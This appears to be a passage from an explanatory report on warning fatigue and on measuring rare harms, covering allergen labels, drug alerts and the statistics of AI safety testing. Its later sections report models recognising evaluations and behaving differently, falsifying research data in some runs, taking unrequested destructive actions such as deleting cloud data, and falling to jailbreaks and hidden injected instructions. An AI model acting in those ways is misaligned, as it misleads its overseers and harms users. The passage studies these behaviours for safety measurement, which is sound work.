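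Canada officially advises people with food allergies to avoid every product that carries a warning for their allergen, but many allergists allow exceptions. Of the 63 allergists who answered Graham's survey, 83 percent would let some of their child patients eat such products, and 69 percent would let some of their adult patients. They usually decided by how much of the food the patient had tolerated in a feeding test, but only 19 percent used a specific cut-off. Half of the respondents thought the warnings were not useful in their present form. The respondents make up only 29 percent of Canada's allergists, and most of them run feeding tests every week, so they may be more relaxed about small doses than their colleagues.

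### How the warning lost its meaning

Where warnings are voluntary, each company weighs its own costs. Printing a warning costs almost nothing, while testing costs more and cleaning a production line thoroughly costs more still. By adding a needless warning, a company risks losing only a few allergic customers, many of whom may buy the product anyway. It may face a recall or a lawsuit if someone falls ill after eating a product without a warning.

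A cautious company lawyer will therefore recommend the warning whatever the actual risk. The harm falls on allergic shoppers, who lose foods they could safely eat, and on companies that warn only when they must, whose warnings shoppers don't believe.

The evidence for this motive is mostly indirect. Hirst's glossary lists "alibi" and "defensive" labelling as other names for the practice, and many consumers suspect the motive, but neither the names nor the suspicion documents how companies decide. The audit results fit this motive well, but they would also fit companies that don't know how much contamination they have.

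Shoppers then learn from experience that nearly everyone who ignores the label has no reaction. In the Canadian samples, 5 percent of the products with a peanut warning contained peanut, and a serving of the most contaminated one would cause a reaction in at most 4 percent of people with peanut allergy. The average risk for an allergic person is therefore at most 1 in 500 per serving. At that rate, someone who ate one such product a week would expect a reaction about once in ten years, and most people would go much longer without one.

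Avoiding every product with a label like this rules out a large part of the supermarket for very little extra safety. Ignoring the labels is usually safe, but it can expose someone with a hazelnut allergy to a product like the bar that contained 2,167 mg/kg of hazelnut. Stricter advice does not solve the problem, because patients often don't follow it. *Accidental allergic reactions to food in adolescents and adults* reports that after 58 positive food challenges, 52 percent of patients followed a less strict diet than their doctors had advised. Patients were more likely to do this if their doctors had also told them to avoid products with warning labels.

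### Do ignored warnings make people ill?

Several studies connect ignored warnings with reactions, but none shows how many reactions heeding the warnings would have prevented. In *Unexpected allergic reactions to food, a prospective study*, Dutch researchers followed 152 allergic adults for an average of about ten months and recorded 118 unexpected reactions. Packaged products caused 44 percent of them. Of 47 products the researchers collected for analysis, a third contained the suspected allergen. They named labelling problems and risk-taking by some patients among the main causes. Labelling problems include missing warnings, however, so these figures don't show how many reactions came from ignoring labels.

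A Canadian study of anaphylaxis in children found that a third of the exposures happened while an adult was supervising. According to Allergic Living, more than 65 percent of those adults were caregivers other than a parent, and many had ignored a "may contain" label. This is the most direct link between ignored labels and serious reactions. But a babysitter who overlooks a warning may not know what it means, which is a different problem from a parent who has stopped believing it.

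Other evidence relies on people's memories. In Chafei's Lebanese survey, about 16 percent of respondents with an allergy in the household reported an accidental exposure after ignoring a warning, and 26 percent reported one after failing to read the label. People remember a meal that made them ill much better than meals that did not, and they may blame the wrong food.

*Reactivity to allergenic food contaminants* (Fiocchi, Monaci and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, reports no reactions among 59 Italian children with a history of anaphylaxis who ate ordinary products that carried a warning. Under medical supervision, 30 children with hazelnut allergy ate rising portions of wafer biscuits, and 29 with milk allergy ate rising portions of dark chocolate pralines. The biscuits had no detectable hazelnut, so the hazelnut result shows little. The pralines contained 8 to 35 mg/kg of milk protein,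 and an older child who ate the largest amount at the highest concentration would have had about 2 mg. With only 29 children, a true reaction rate of up to about 10 percent could still have produced no reactions. The experiment also covered only two products, and neither was among the badly contaminated chocolates that audits occasionally find.

Many allergic people ignore the warnings, and some have reactions as a result, but researchers don't know how many reactions this causes. To find out, they would have to record what allergic people eat every day, including the products that cause no reaction, and compare the reaction rates for food with and without warnings.

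### Adding sesame on purpose

American bakeries found a way to label an allergen accurately that left allergic customers worse off. The FASTER Act of 2021 added sesame to the major allergens that American companies must declare, as AAAAI's *Food Labels* explains, and the requirement took effect on 1 January 2023. Companies also had to control accidental contamination with sesame, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not accept a "may contain" warning as a substitute for good manufacturing practice. Sesame seeds are small and spread easily, so a bakery that makes seeded and plain buns on the same equipment can't easily keep seeds out of the plain ones.

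Some companies added a little sesame to their products and declared it. Aleccia (2022), writing for the Associated Press in *New Label Law Has Unintended Effect*, reported that the restaurant chain Olive Garden was adding a small amount of sesame flour to its breadsticks, and that a West Coast bakery company had done the same with its hamburger and hot dog buns. Once sesame is a declared ingredient, the company no longer has to keep it out. People with sesame allergy who had eaten these products for years could no longer eat them. The reports document decisions by individual companies, and they don't show how much of the bread on sale changed or whether anyone had a reaction because of it.

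The FDA said that adding an allergen and declaring it was legal, but that it did not support the practice because it made safe food harder to find. In June 2024 it sent a warning letter to Bimbo Bakeries USA, which makes Sara Lee bread, for the related practice of listing sesame or tree nuts as ingredients in products whose recipes contained none. The company could comply by correcting the labels, but the law would also have allowed it to add the sesame.

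Inaccurate warnings are therefore only part of the problem. The sesame declarations were true, and nobody had reason to ignore them. But the law gave companies an incentive to add sesame, because adding it was cheaper than controlling it, and set no limit on how many products a company could make unsafe for allergic people.

### Drug alerts that doctors override

Warning fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings that appear often but are seldom relevant. Researchers can test for it more easily in medicine than in supermarkets because prescribing software records each safety alert and what the doctor does next.

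In many systems, doctors override most of these alerts. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in the review *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found override rates from 49 to 96 percent. Overriding is often the right decision, such as when a patient has taken the two drugs together for years. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, found that clinicians overrode about 53 percent of alerts and that about 53 percent of the overrides in a reviewed sample were appropriate. By that estimate, clinicians wrongly overrode about a quarter of all alerts.

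In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians to look for the cause of alert fatigue. For each additional reminder in a visit, the likelihood that the clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30 percent. It also fell by 10 percent for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. A heavy workload by itself made no difference, and acceptance of a newly introduced alert did not decline over time. The study was observational, but it suggests that needless repetition reduces acceptance more than the passage of time does.

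If so, a hospital should get better results from fewer or more selective alerts. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two American hospitals that used the same list of dangerous drug combinations. Clinicians accepted 29 percent of alerts at the hospital that displayed them differently according to severity, and 10 percent at the hospital that treated them alike. For the most severe combinations, they accepted 100 percent and 34 percent. The software at the first hospital did not let a doctor go ahead with both drugs in those cases, which helps explain the 100 percent. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways.

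A randomised trial that counted injuries instead of clicks gives stronger evidence. In *The Effectiveness of a New Generation of Computerized Drug Alerts*, Tamblyn, Eguale and colleagues (2012) studied 81 family doctors and 5,628 patients aged 65 or over who took sedatives, antidepressants or similar drugs that can cause falls. Half the doctors saw standard commercial alerts. The others saw an estimate of each patient's risk of injury and how each prescription change would affect it. Patients whose doctors saw the risk estimates had 1.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 (confidence interval 0.2 to 3.2). The effect was small, and greatest in the patients with the highest initial risk.

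Forcing people to obey a warning can also be dangerous. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians. It tested an alert that almost completely blocked them from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic. The alert worked 57 percent of the time, compared with 13.5 percent for the usual procedure. The researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

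### Inattention and distrust

"Fatigue" covers two processes. In *habituation*, people stop noticing a warning because they have seen it often, even if it is always correct. In *reasoned distrust*, they notice the warning but disregard it because experience tells them it is probably wrong.

Separate experiments have isolated the effects of repetition and false alarms on how people respond to warnings. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) had people install phone apps over three weeks, some of which displayed a warning about risky permissions. Participants heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warning changed its appearance each time. Both versions gave the same information, so the difference must come from attention. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson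 and Deaton (1995) instead varied how often an alarm was true, from 25 to 75 percent. Most volunteers noticed the alarms but responded to about the same share of them as were true.

A new colour or a moving symbol can help against habituation, but it doesn't reduce distrust and may increase it by drawing more attention to false alarms. Reducing distrust requires fewer false alarms, which is the aim of the Codex rule that companies should warn only above the action level. A chatbot developer whose crisis notice has stopped working would need to find out whether habituation or distrust is responsible before redesigning it.

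Surveys on food labels point mainly to distrust of the warnings. When Graham and colleagues asked what influenced the decision to buy a product with a warning, 54 percent chose the likelihood that the allergen was present, and 52 percent chose having eaten the product before without a reaction. People who give these reasons have read the label and weighed it against what they know. Surveys can miss habituation, though, because people can't report warnings they didn't notice. Only 55 percent of Chafei's respondents always checked for warnings, compared with 82 percent who always checked the ingredients.

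The shoppers' reasoning is sound for a product whose contamination stays the same from lot to lot, but it fails for chocolate. A customer with a hazelnut allergy could have eaten the Canadian bar twice, at 9 and 45 mg/kg, and concluded that it was safe before buying one from the lot with 2,167 mg/kg.

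## Tests of AI models before release

Before releasing an AI model, developers test it for harmful answers. A few dozen trials can show that a model gives them often, but showing that it gives fewer than one in a million takes millions of trials that resemble real use. A shopper with a hazelnut allergy who eats the same chocolate bar twice without a reaction faces the same problem on a smaller scale, because two trials are too few to show that the bar is safe.

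### The rule of three

As in the earlier calculation of one user's yearly risk, the chance that *n* independent outputs are all harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the model's true harm rate. To find out how large *p* could be without making a clean result very surprising, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

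*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This result is called the rule of three. After 300 clean outputs, the 95 percent upper bound on the harm rate is 1 percent, because a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of producing 300 clean outputs. None of the 378 children in the peanut trial had anaphylaxis, so by the same rule the upper bound on the rate is about 0.8 percent.

To show that a harm rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million outputs, none of them harmful. If one is harmful, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million, and if two are, to about 6.3 million.

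A system that only just meets the limit, with a true rate of one harmful output in a million, has a 5 percent chance of passing this test by producing three million clean outputs. At half that rate, the chance is only 22 percent, and a system would need a rate of about one in 28 million to pass nine times out of ten. A larger test that allows some harmful outputs is fairer to the developer. If the tester collects 17 million outputs and accepts up to ten harmful ones, a system at half the limit passes about 77 percent of the time, and a system above the limit still has at most about a 5 percent chance of passing.

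Outputs are much cheaper than flight-hours, so a developer could collect three million of them. The vulnerable subgroup is harder to cover. If it supplies 0.1 percent of the traffic, collecting three million of its outputs would take three billion random outputs, or three days of all the traffic in the invented example. A detector that found every member of the subgroup and wrongly flagged 1 percent of other users would reduce the number to test to about 33 million. A real detector would also miss some members, probably those who say least about their condition, and the test would not measure their harm rate.

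A less strict limit is much easier to check. Showing that the subgroup's harm rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 harmless outputs from the subgroup, or about three million outputs sampled at random.

All these figures assume the trials are independent draws from the traffic the model will receive. A tester who runs 3,000 prompts 1,000 times each gets three million outputs but covers only 3,000 situations. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 triggers a harmful answer every time. The true rate is then a hundred times the limit of one in a million, but the test has a 74 percent chance of including no such prompt. The result also applies only to the version tested, so in principle each update needs a new test.

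### When the grader makes mistakes

A person who spent one minute checking each of three million outputs for harm would need 50,000 hours, or about 28 working years. Developers therefore use other AI models as graders, but the graders' mistakes can easily outnumber the harmful outputs.

Let *s* be the share of harmful outputs that the grader catches and *f* the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. The share of all outputs that it flags is

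*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Suppose the true harm rate is one in a million, the grader catches 90 percent of harmful outputs, and it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. Three million outputs contain about three harmful ones, but the grader flags about 3,000. Counting every flagged output as harmful would overestimate the harm rate by a factor of about 1,000.

Having people review the 3,000 flagged outputs would take about 50 hours at a minute each. That is more practical than subtracting the false alarms, which would require knowing *f* to within about one in a million, and therefore another test in which people check millions of outputs.

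Reviewing flagged outputs doesn't find the harmful ones that the grader missed. If no harmful outputs are found in *n* trials, the upper bound on the harm rate is 3/(*sn*) rather than 3/*n*, where *s* is the share of harmful outputs that the grader catches. A grader that catches only half of them therefore doubles the number of trials needed for the same bound. Developers can estimate *s* only from harmful outputs they already know about, and the grader may catch a smaller share of unfamiliar ones.

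### Advice to victims of abuse

A much smaller test can be enough when failures are common. Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, tested how chatbots advise people whose abusers use technology to stalk, monitor or control them. Ordinary security advice can be dangerous for these people, because changing a password may alert the abuser and resetting a phone may destroy evidence.

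The researchers used an AI model to extract 2,797 questions from a decade of posts on Reddit's stalking forum. They chose 50, in proportion to the kinds of technology involved, and asked five chatbots each question in September 2025. Three of the chatbots were general-purpose, and the other two, HopeChat and Ruth, were built to support victims of domestic violence. Two researchers compared each response with a reference answer and labelled it "damaging guidance" if any part of it might increase the danger or destroy evidence. For example, Claude, GPT and Ruth advised victims to unblock an abuser on Facebook to recover old messages, without mentioning the risk of renewed contact.

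| System | Responses with damaging guidance (of 50) | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13 | 26 percent | 15.9–39.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 12 | 24 percent | 14.3–37.4 |
| Ruth | 10 | 20 percent | 11.2–33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 16 percent | 8.3–28.5 |
| HopeChat | 6 | 12 percent | 5.6–23.8 |

The intervals all overlap, so the audit doesn't show which chatbot is safest. Reliably detecting even a difference as large as 12 versus 26 percent would take about 120 questions per system. Estimating a rate of 20 percent to within three percentage points would take about 700.

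Yet the audit is large enough to show that all five systems did badly. The lower end of HopeChat's interval is 5.6 percent, more than fifty times a limit of 1 in 1,000. Fifty responses can therefore be enough to show that a system exceeds a strict limit, but even if all fifty had been harmless, the audit would have shown only that the system's rate was below about 6 percent. A regulator with little money could use small audits like this to find the worst failures and leave the developer to prove that the remaining rate is low.

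HopeChat's result also shows why a low harm rate isn't enough. The chatbot gave no substantive technical guidance in more than half of its responses, so it had fewer chances to say something dangerous. The researchers found damaging guidance in 17.3 percent of the relevant web pages that Google returned for the same questions, so a victim who searched the web instead would not clearly be safer. The comparison is rough because the researchers excluded irrelevant web pages but counted every chatbot response.

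The 12 to 26 percent figures are close to a subgroup harm rate, since the questions come from people who say they are being stalked or harassed. But they count bad outputs, and nobody tracked what happened to victims who took the advice. The two graders agreed only moderately well on chatbot responses, with a kappa of 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The AI model that extracted the questions may also have dropped details that would have prompted more careful advice. The chatbots have changed since September 2025, so the figures are better evidence about the method than about current systems.

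### Why OpenAI's error rates are not traffic rates

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers topics including self-harm, mental health and the safety of users under 18. OpenAI reports that Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every safety category. For users under 18, Astra improved in all six categories tested, including self-harm, sexual content and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The largest gains were in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges.

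OpenAI's main test set, Production Benchmarks, consists of conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use. OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, because the models had become too good at the earlier tests for the scores to be informative. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic, mainly because the test set focuses on these cases, but also because the tests run without the filters and other safeguards used in ChatGPT.

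The warning is especially important for anyone setting a limit. Suppose a model fails in 5 percent of hard conversations and never in the others. If one conversation in 1,000 is hard, the model fails in 1 in 20,000 conversations overall. If one in 100,000 is hard, it fails in 1 in 2 million. The test score is the same in both cases, so a reader can't work out the overall failure rate without knowing how common hard conversations are.

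OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which carries the same warning, shows how much scores on such tests can change. It compares two versions of GPT-5 released less than two months apart in 2025. A score of 1 means every response was acceptable.

| Test | August 2025 version | October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm (user expresses intent) | 0.874 | 0.933 |
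| Sexual content involving minors | 0.906 | 0.959 |

The mental health scores do not mean that 73 percent of users in distress received a bad answer in August, or that 7 percent did in October.

The precision of a score also depends on sample size. If the October self-harm score of 0.933 came from 100 conversations, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 0.86 to 0.97; if it came from 1,000, the interval would run from about 0.92 to 0.95. Neither sample would be large enough to measure a rate of one in a million, and both would cover only the hard conversations.

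Improvement on a hard test set can also come partly from how the developer chose the questions. If testers collect the prompts on which an old model fails, a new model with different weaknesses will do better on them even if it is no safer overall. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse than Astra because the attacks had been written to defeat earlier models. To check that Astra's improvement was more general, it generated half of the attacks with a program it had not used in Astra's training.

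Hard test sets are still useful for finding failures and checking whether a fix worked. They may even be a better guide to the vulnerable subgroup than a random sample of traffic, since people in crisis are more likely to have difficult conversations. But the developer would need to show how closely the test resembles what those people write.

Another set of tests more closely resembles real conversations about mental health. An AI model plays a user over many messages and responds to the chatbot's replies, which can reveal problems that appear only in long conversations. OpenAI reports the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with its policies, and found that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The simulated users are deliberately adversarial, so these error rates don't measure how often errors occur in real use either.

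Reporting the share of messages that are safe can also make long conversations look safer than they are. If 98 percent of messages are safe and failures are independent, a conversation with 30 chatbot messages has a 45 percent chance of containing at least one unsafe message. OpenAI already publishes a cumulative figure like this for attacks on Astra. When the testing company Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that the model read, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5 percent, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It would be more useful to report the chance that a vulnerable user receives at least one unsafe message over a month of conversations than the share of messages that are safe.

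### Replaying real work

A developer can estimate how often a failure will happen in practice by testing the new model on a sample of past traffic. OpenAI did this with 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding tool. For each task, it deleted the last turn of the conversation and had the new model produce a replacement. Another model simulated the responses of the software tools. A monitoring model then graded the severity of the new model's behaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

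Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 on the same tasks (0.135 percent). If the flags were independent, the 95 percent intervals would be about 0.043 to 0.088 percent for Astra and 0.106 to 0.169 percent for Sol. These intervals don't overlap, so the improvement is probably real, at least as the monitor measures it. Neither model received a flag at severity 4, which by the rule of three puts the rate of such flags below about 1 in 18,000.

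Unlike the hard-prompt scores, these figures can be read as rates. Astra received a severe flag on about one task in 1,600. To show a rate below one in a million, the simulation would have to be about 55 times larger and produce no flags. The flags are also a model's judgements, and a few false alarms among the 34 would change the rate noticeably.

The traffic came from OpenAI's employees, who may use Codex very differently from the public, and OpenAI presents the result mainly as evidence about risk inside the company. The simulated tools were also imperfect. A judge model given pairs of real and simulated records mistook the Astra simulation for the real record 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected for a perfect simulation.

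A developer could replay conversations with users in a mental health crisis in the same way, which would give a much better estimate of this subgroup's harm rate than a hard test set. The developer's privacy policy would have to allow this use of sensitive conversations. Replay would also be more limited here than for a single coding task, because the recorded user was replying to the old model. Once the new model gives a different answer, nobody knows what the user would have said next, so a replay can test one new turn but not the weeks of conversation in which a delusion might grow. Simulated users can continue the conversation, but then the tester has to show that they behave like real people in crisis.

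### Models that recognise a test

Replaying real traffic doesn't help much if the model can tell that it is in a test and behaves differently. In the Codex simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 percent of tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. When OpenAI repeated the comparison without tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer severe flags than Sol. Awareness expressed in the written reasoning therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but a model could also recognise a test without writing that down.

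Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found more awareness of being tested in its own evaluation of Astra. Across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that false data would cause. The rule of three puts the second rate below about 1 in 6,700. Apollo did not regard these low rates as substantial evidence about how well Astra would behave elsewhere, partly because Astra mentioned being evaluated so often.

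Apollo's caution is justified, because the rule of three accounts only for sampling error. If a model is more careful in tests than in use, three million test outputs will give a precise estimate of a harm rate that is too low. Tests can also make a model look more harmful than it is in use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, saw Astra attack outside targets in simulated security exercises and could not tell whether this was because it suspected the targets were fake.

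Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's November system card, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz expects later models in the series to recognize every test unless OpenAI changes its approach. That prediction is an extrapolation from two models. A chatbot may also have less reason to behave differently in a test about low mood than in one about sabotage, but this should be checked, for example by comparing the failure rate in tests with the rate in similar conversations after release.

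### Estimating rates too low to sample

Researchers have tried to get more information from each trial so that they don't need millions of them. An ordinary test asks each prompt once and records a pass or a failure. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each prompt's probability of failure directly. A prompt that produces a bad answer once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly pass an ordinary test, but it is more informative about the risk than a prompt that fails once in a trillion.

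Their method focuses on the prompts most likely to cause a failure. Each prompt gets a score of −ln(−ln *p*), where *p* is its probability of failure, so riskier prompts score higher. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score increases. The researchers fit a line to the highest scores in the test set and extend it to estimate how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. The method is based on extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

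In an invented example, the riskiest prompt in a typical set of 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad answer, and the riskiest in a set of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Extending the line gives these forecasts:

| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest one produces a bad answer |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
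| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 15 |

A tester who ran each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failures and might conclude that the model was safe, but the forecast is that failures will appear within the first million prompts.

Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts could predict failures across up to a thousand times as many queries as in the test. The failures included help with making dangerous chemicals and attempts by a model to gain power. At that range, a test of 1,000 prompts could be used to forecast failures across a million queries, but a chatbot with a billion outputs a day reaches that number in less than two minutes. A forecast for one day's traffic would require about a million test prompts.

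The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same population as the real ones and that the line stays straight beyond the data. Either assumption can fail if users discover a new kind of prompt. Allergists' estimates of the ED01 similarly depend on the curve they choose. The tester also needs a way to measure very small probabilities. For a single harmful sentence, the tester can multiply the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. But a chatbot can encourage suicide in countless different sentences, and estimating their combined probability takes repeated sampling and a reliable grader.

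Wu and Hilton's earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), posed the more general problem of estimating the probability of an output too rare to find by random sampling. One approach they compared is *importance sampling*, in which the tester picks inputs that are likely to cause the failure and then gives each one less weight to correct for having picked it too often.

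Suppose one real conversation in a million contains a certain kind of dangerous request, and a tester raises its share to one in ten. In a test of 10,000 conversations, 1,000 contain the request, and the model fails in 50 of them. The tester has made these conversations 100,000 times as common as they really are, so each failure counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. The estimated real-world failure rate is 50 ÷ 100,000 ÷ 10,000, or one in 20 million. With random sampling, the tester would expect to need tens of millions of conversations to see even one or two failures.

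Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a probability distribution to the model's internal scores for possible outputs and extending it to rare ones. This was less accurate than importance sampling, but both were more accurate than ordinary random sampling. However, Wu and Hilton used very small language models, looked only at the next word or word fragment the model would produce, and drew inputs from distributions they could specify exactly, which nobody can do for the messages a person in crisis might send.

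The same correction could make the developers' hard test sets much more informative. If OpenAI published how often each kind of hard conversation occurs in its traffic, outsiders could weight the failures by those frequencies and roughly estimate the harm rate for the kinds of conversation the test covers. They could also estimate separate rates for teenagers or people in crisis if OpenAI gave the frequencies for those groups. The weighted rates would still omit dangers nobody thought to test for.

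## Records of real AI use and of injuries

OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. Outsiders would need this information, among other data, to turn test scores into a harm rate. The estimates don't cover how often ChatGPT answers these people badly or how many it injures. Doctors and lawyers have described people who came to harm after long conversations with chatbots, but such cases can't show how common the harm is and seldom prove that the chatbot caused it.

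### How many users are in crisis

The estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the percentages into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
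| Psychosis or mania | 0.07 percent | 560,000 | 0.01 percent |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15 percent | 1.2 million | 0.05 percent |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 percent | 1.2 million | 0.03 percent |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up. For suicide, the share of messages uses a broader definition than the share of users because it includes implicit signs.

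By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the 2025 percentages, about 630,000 of them would show signs of psychosis or mania and 1.35 million signs of suicidal planning. The percentages may have changed since, but researchers were still citing them a year later.

These numbers measure the size of the vulnerable subgroup, but not how many of its members were exposed to harmful outputs. Similarly, a supermarket could know how many of its customers had a peanut allergy without knowing how many of them had eaten a peanut. The numbers are also not evidence that ChatGPT caused the crises. Platformer cites an estimate that about one in eight young American adults seriously considered suicide in 2024, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal.

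A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected in a year. The yearly total would be 560,000 if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, and about 29 million if they were different people each week. This matters for a limit on harm per person, because someone who is unwell for months has many more conversations that could go wrong.

OpenAI also reported that an update to its GPT-5 model had reduced the rate of responses that fell short of its policies, compared with the August 2025 version. The rate fell by an estimated 65 percent in difficult conversations about psychosis and similar problems, 65 percent for suicide and self-harm, and about 80 percent for emotional reliance. OpenAI did not give the rates before or after the update.

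Without those rates, we can't tell how much harm the improvement prevented. Suppose each of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning received one important response a week. If 10 percent of these responses were bad before the update, a 65 percent fall would reduce the number from 120,000 a week to 42,000. If 0.1 percent were bad, it would fall from 1,200 to 420. A bad response here means any that did not fully comply with OpenAI's policies, which may include many that would hurt nobody.

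Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave some early results from live traffic, again without rates. OpenAI had tried the new models on samples of users and compared their responses with those of the older models. It said the error bars were wide because bad responses were extremely rare and the samples were fairly small. On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor in prepared tests but slightly better with real users, though OpenAI had little statistical confidence in the second result. The prepared tests focus on near-worst cases, so both results may be right.

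### False alarms among flagged conversations

As with the graders used in tests before release, false alarms from OpenAI's detectors can outnumber the real cases. *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that really are unsafe, and *recall* is the share of unsafe conversations that the detector flags. OpenAI said in a footnote that it has to accept some false alarms, which lower precision, to get useful recall. It compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

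OpenAI's estimate of the share of messages with signs of psychosis or mania is also one in 10,000. Suppose a detector checks one million conversations and catches 90 of the 100 genuine cases. The number of false alarms then depends on how often it flags the other 999,900.

| Other conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms | Genuine cases flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
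| 1 in 100 | about 10,000 | 90 | 99 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | 90 | 92 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 100 | 90 | 53 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | 90 | 10 percent |

If a detector correctly clears 99 percent of ordinary conversations, 99 percent of its flags would still be false. Counting the flags as cases would put the prevalence at about 1 percent, a hundred times too high. In the last row, the number of flags equals the number of real cases only because the ten false alarms offset the ten cases that the detector missed.

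OpenAI did not publish the precision or recall of its detectors with the estimates, so outsiders can't tell whether the 0.07 percent is too high or too low, or by how much. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues point out in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least, so a detector may miss some of the most serious cases. They also note that two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind.

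### When clinicians disagree

Even a perfect detector would need a definition of a bad response, and experts don't always agree on which responses are bad. For OpenAI, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of the models' responses to serious mental health situations. They agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time, which OpenAI called fair agreement.

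Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If two clinicians each rejected half the responses at random, they would agree 50 percent of the time, and 71 to 77 percent agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54, somewhat below the 0.60 in the audit of advice to abuse victims. If each rejected only a fifth, they would agree 68 percent of the time by chance, and kappa would be below 0.3.

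Disagreement on this scale can change a harm rate severalfold. Suppose two clinicians each reject 20 percent of the responses and give the same verdict on 74 percent. Then both reject the same 7 percent, and at least one rejects 33 percent. A developer could report either figure as the rate of bad responses.

Allergists had a similar problem with faint hives and single sneezes, which they handled by setting strict criteria before the trial began. Clinicians would probably agree more often about a narrow event, such as a response that encourages a suicide attempt, than about whether a response was desirable. But a narrow definition leaves out responses that are merely cold or unhelpful, some of which may also do harm.

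### What Anthropic found in Claude's traffic

In *Who's in Charge?*, the most detailed public study of real AI use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to grade 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with Claude's, or lead the user to act against their own values. On their scale, the risk to beliefs is severe if Claude confirmed a delusion or gave the user fabricated information.

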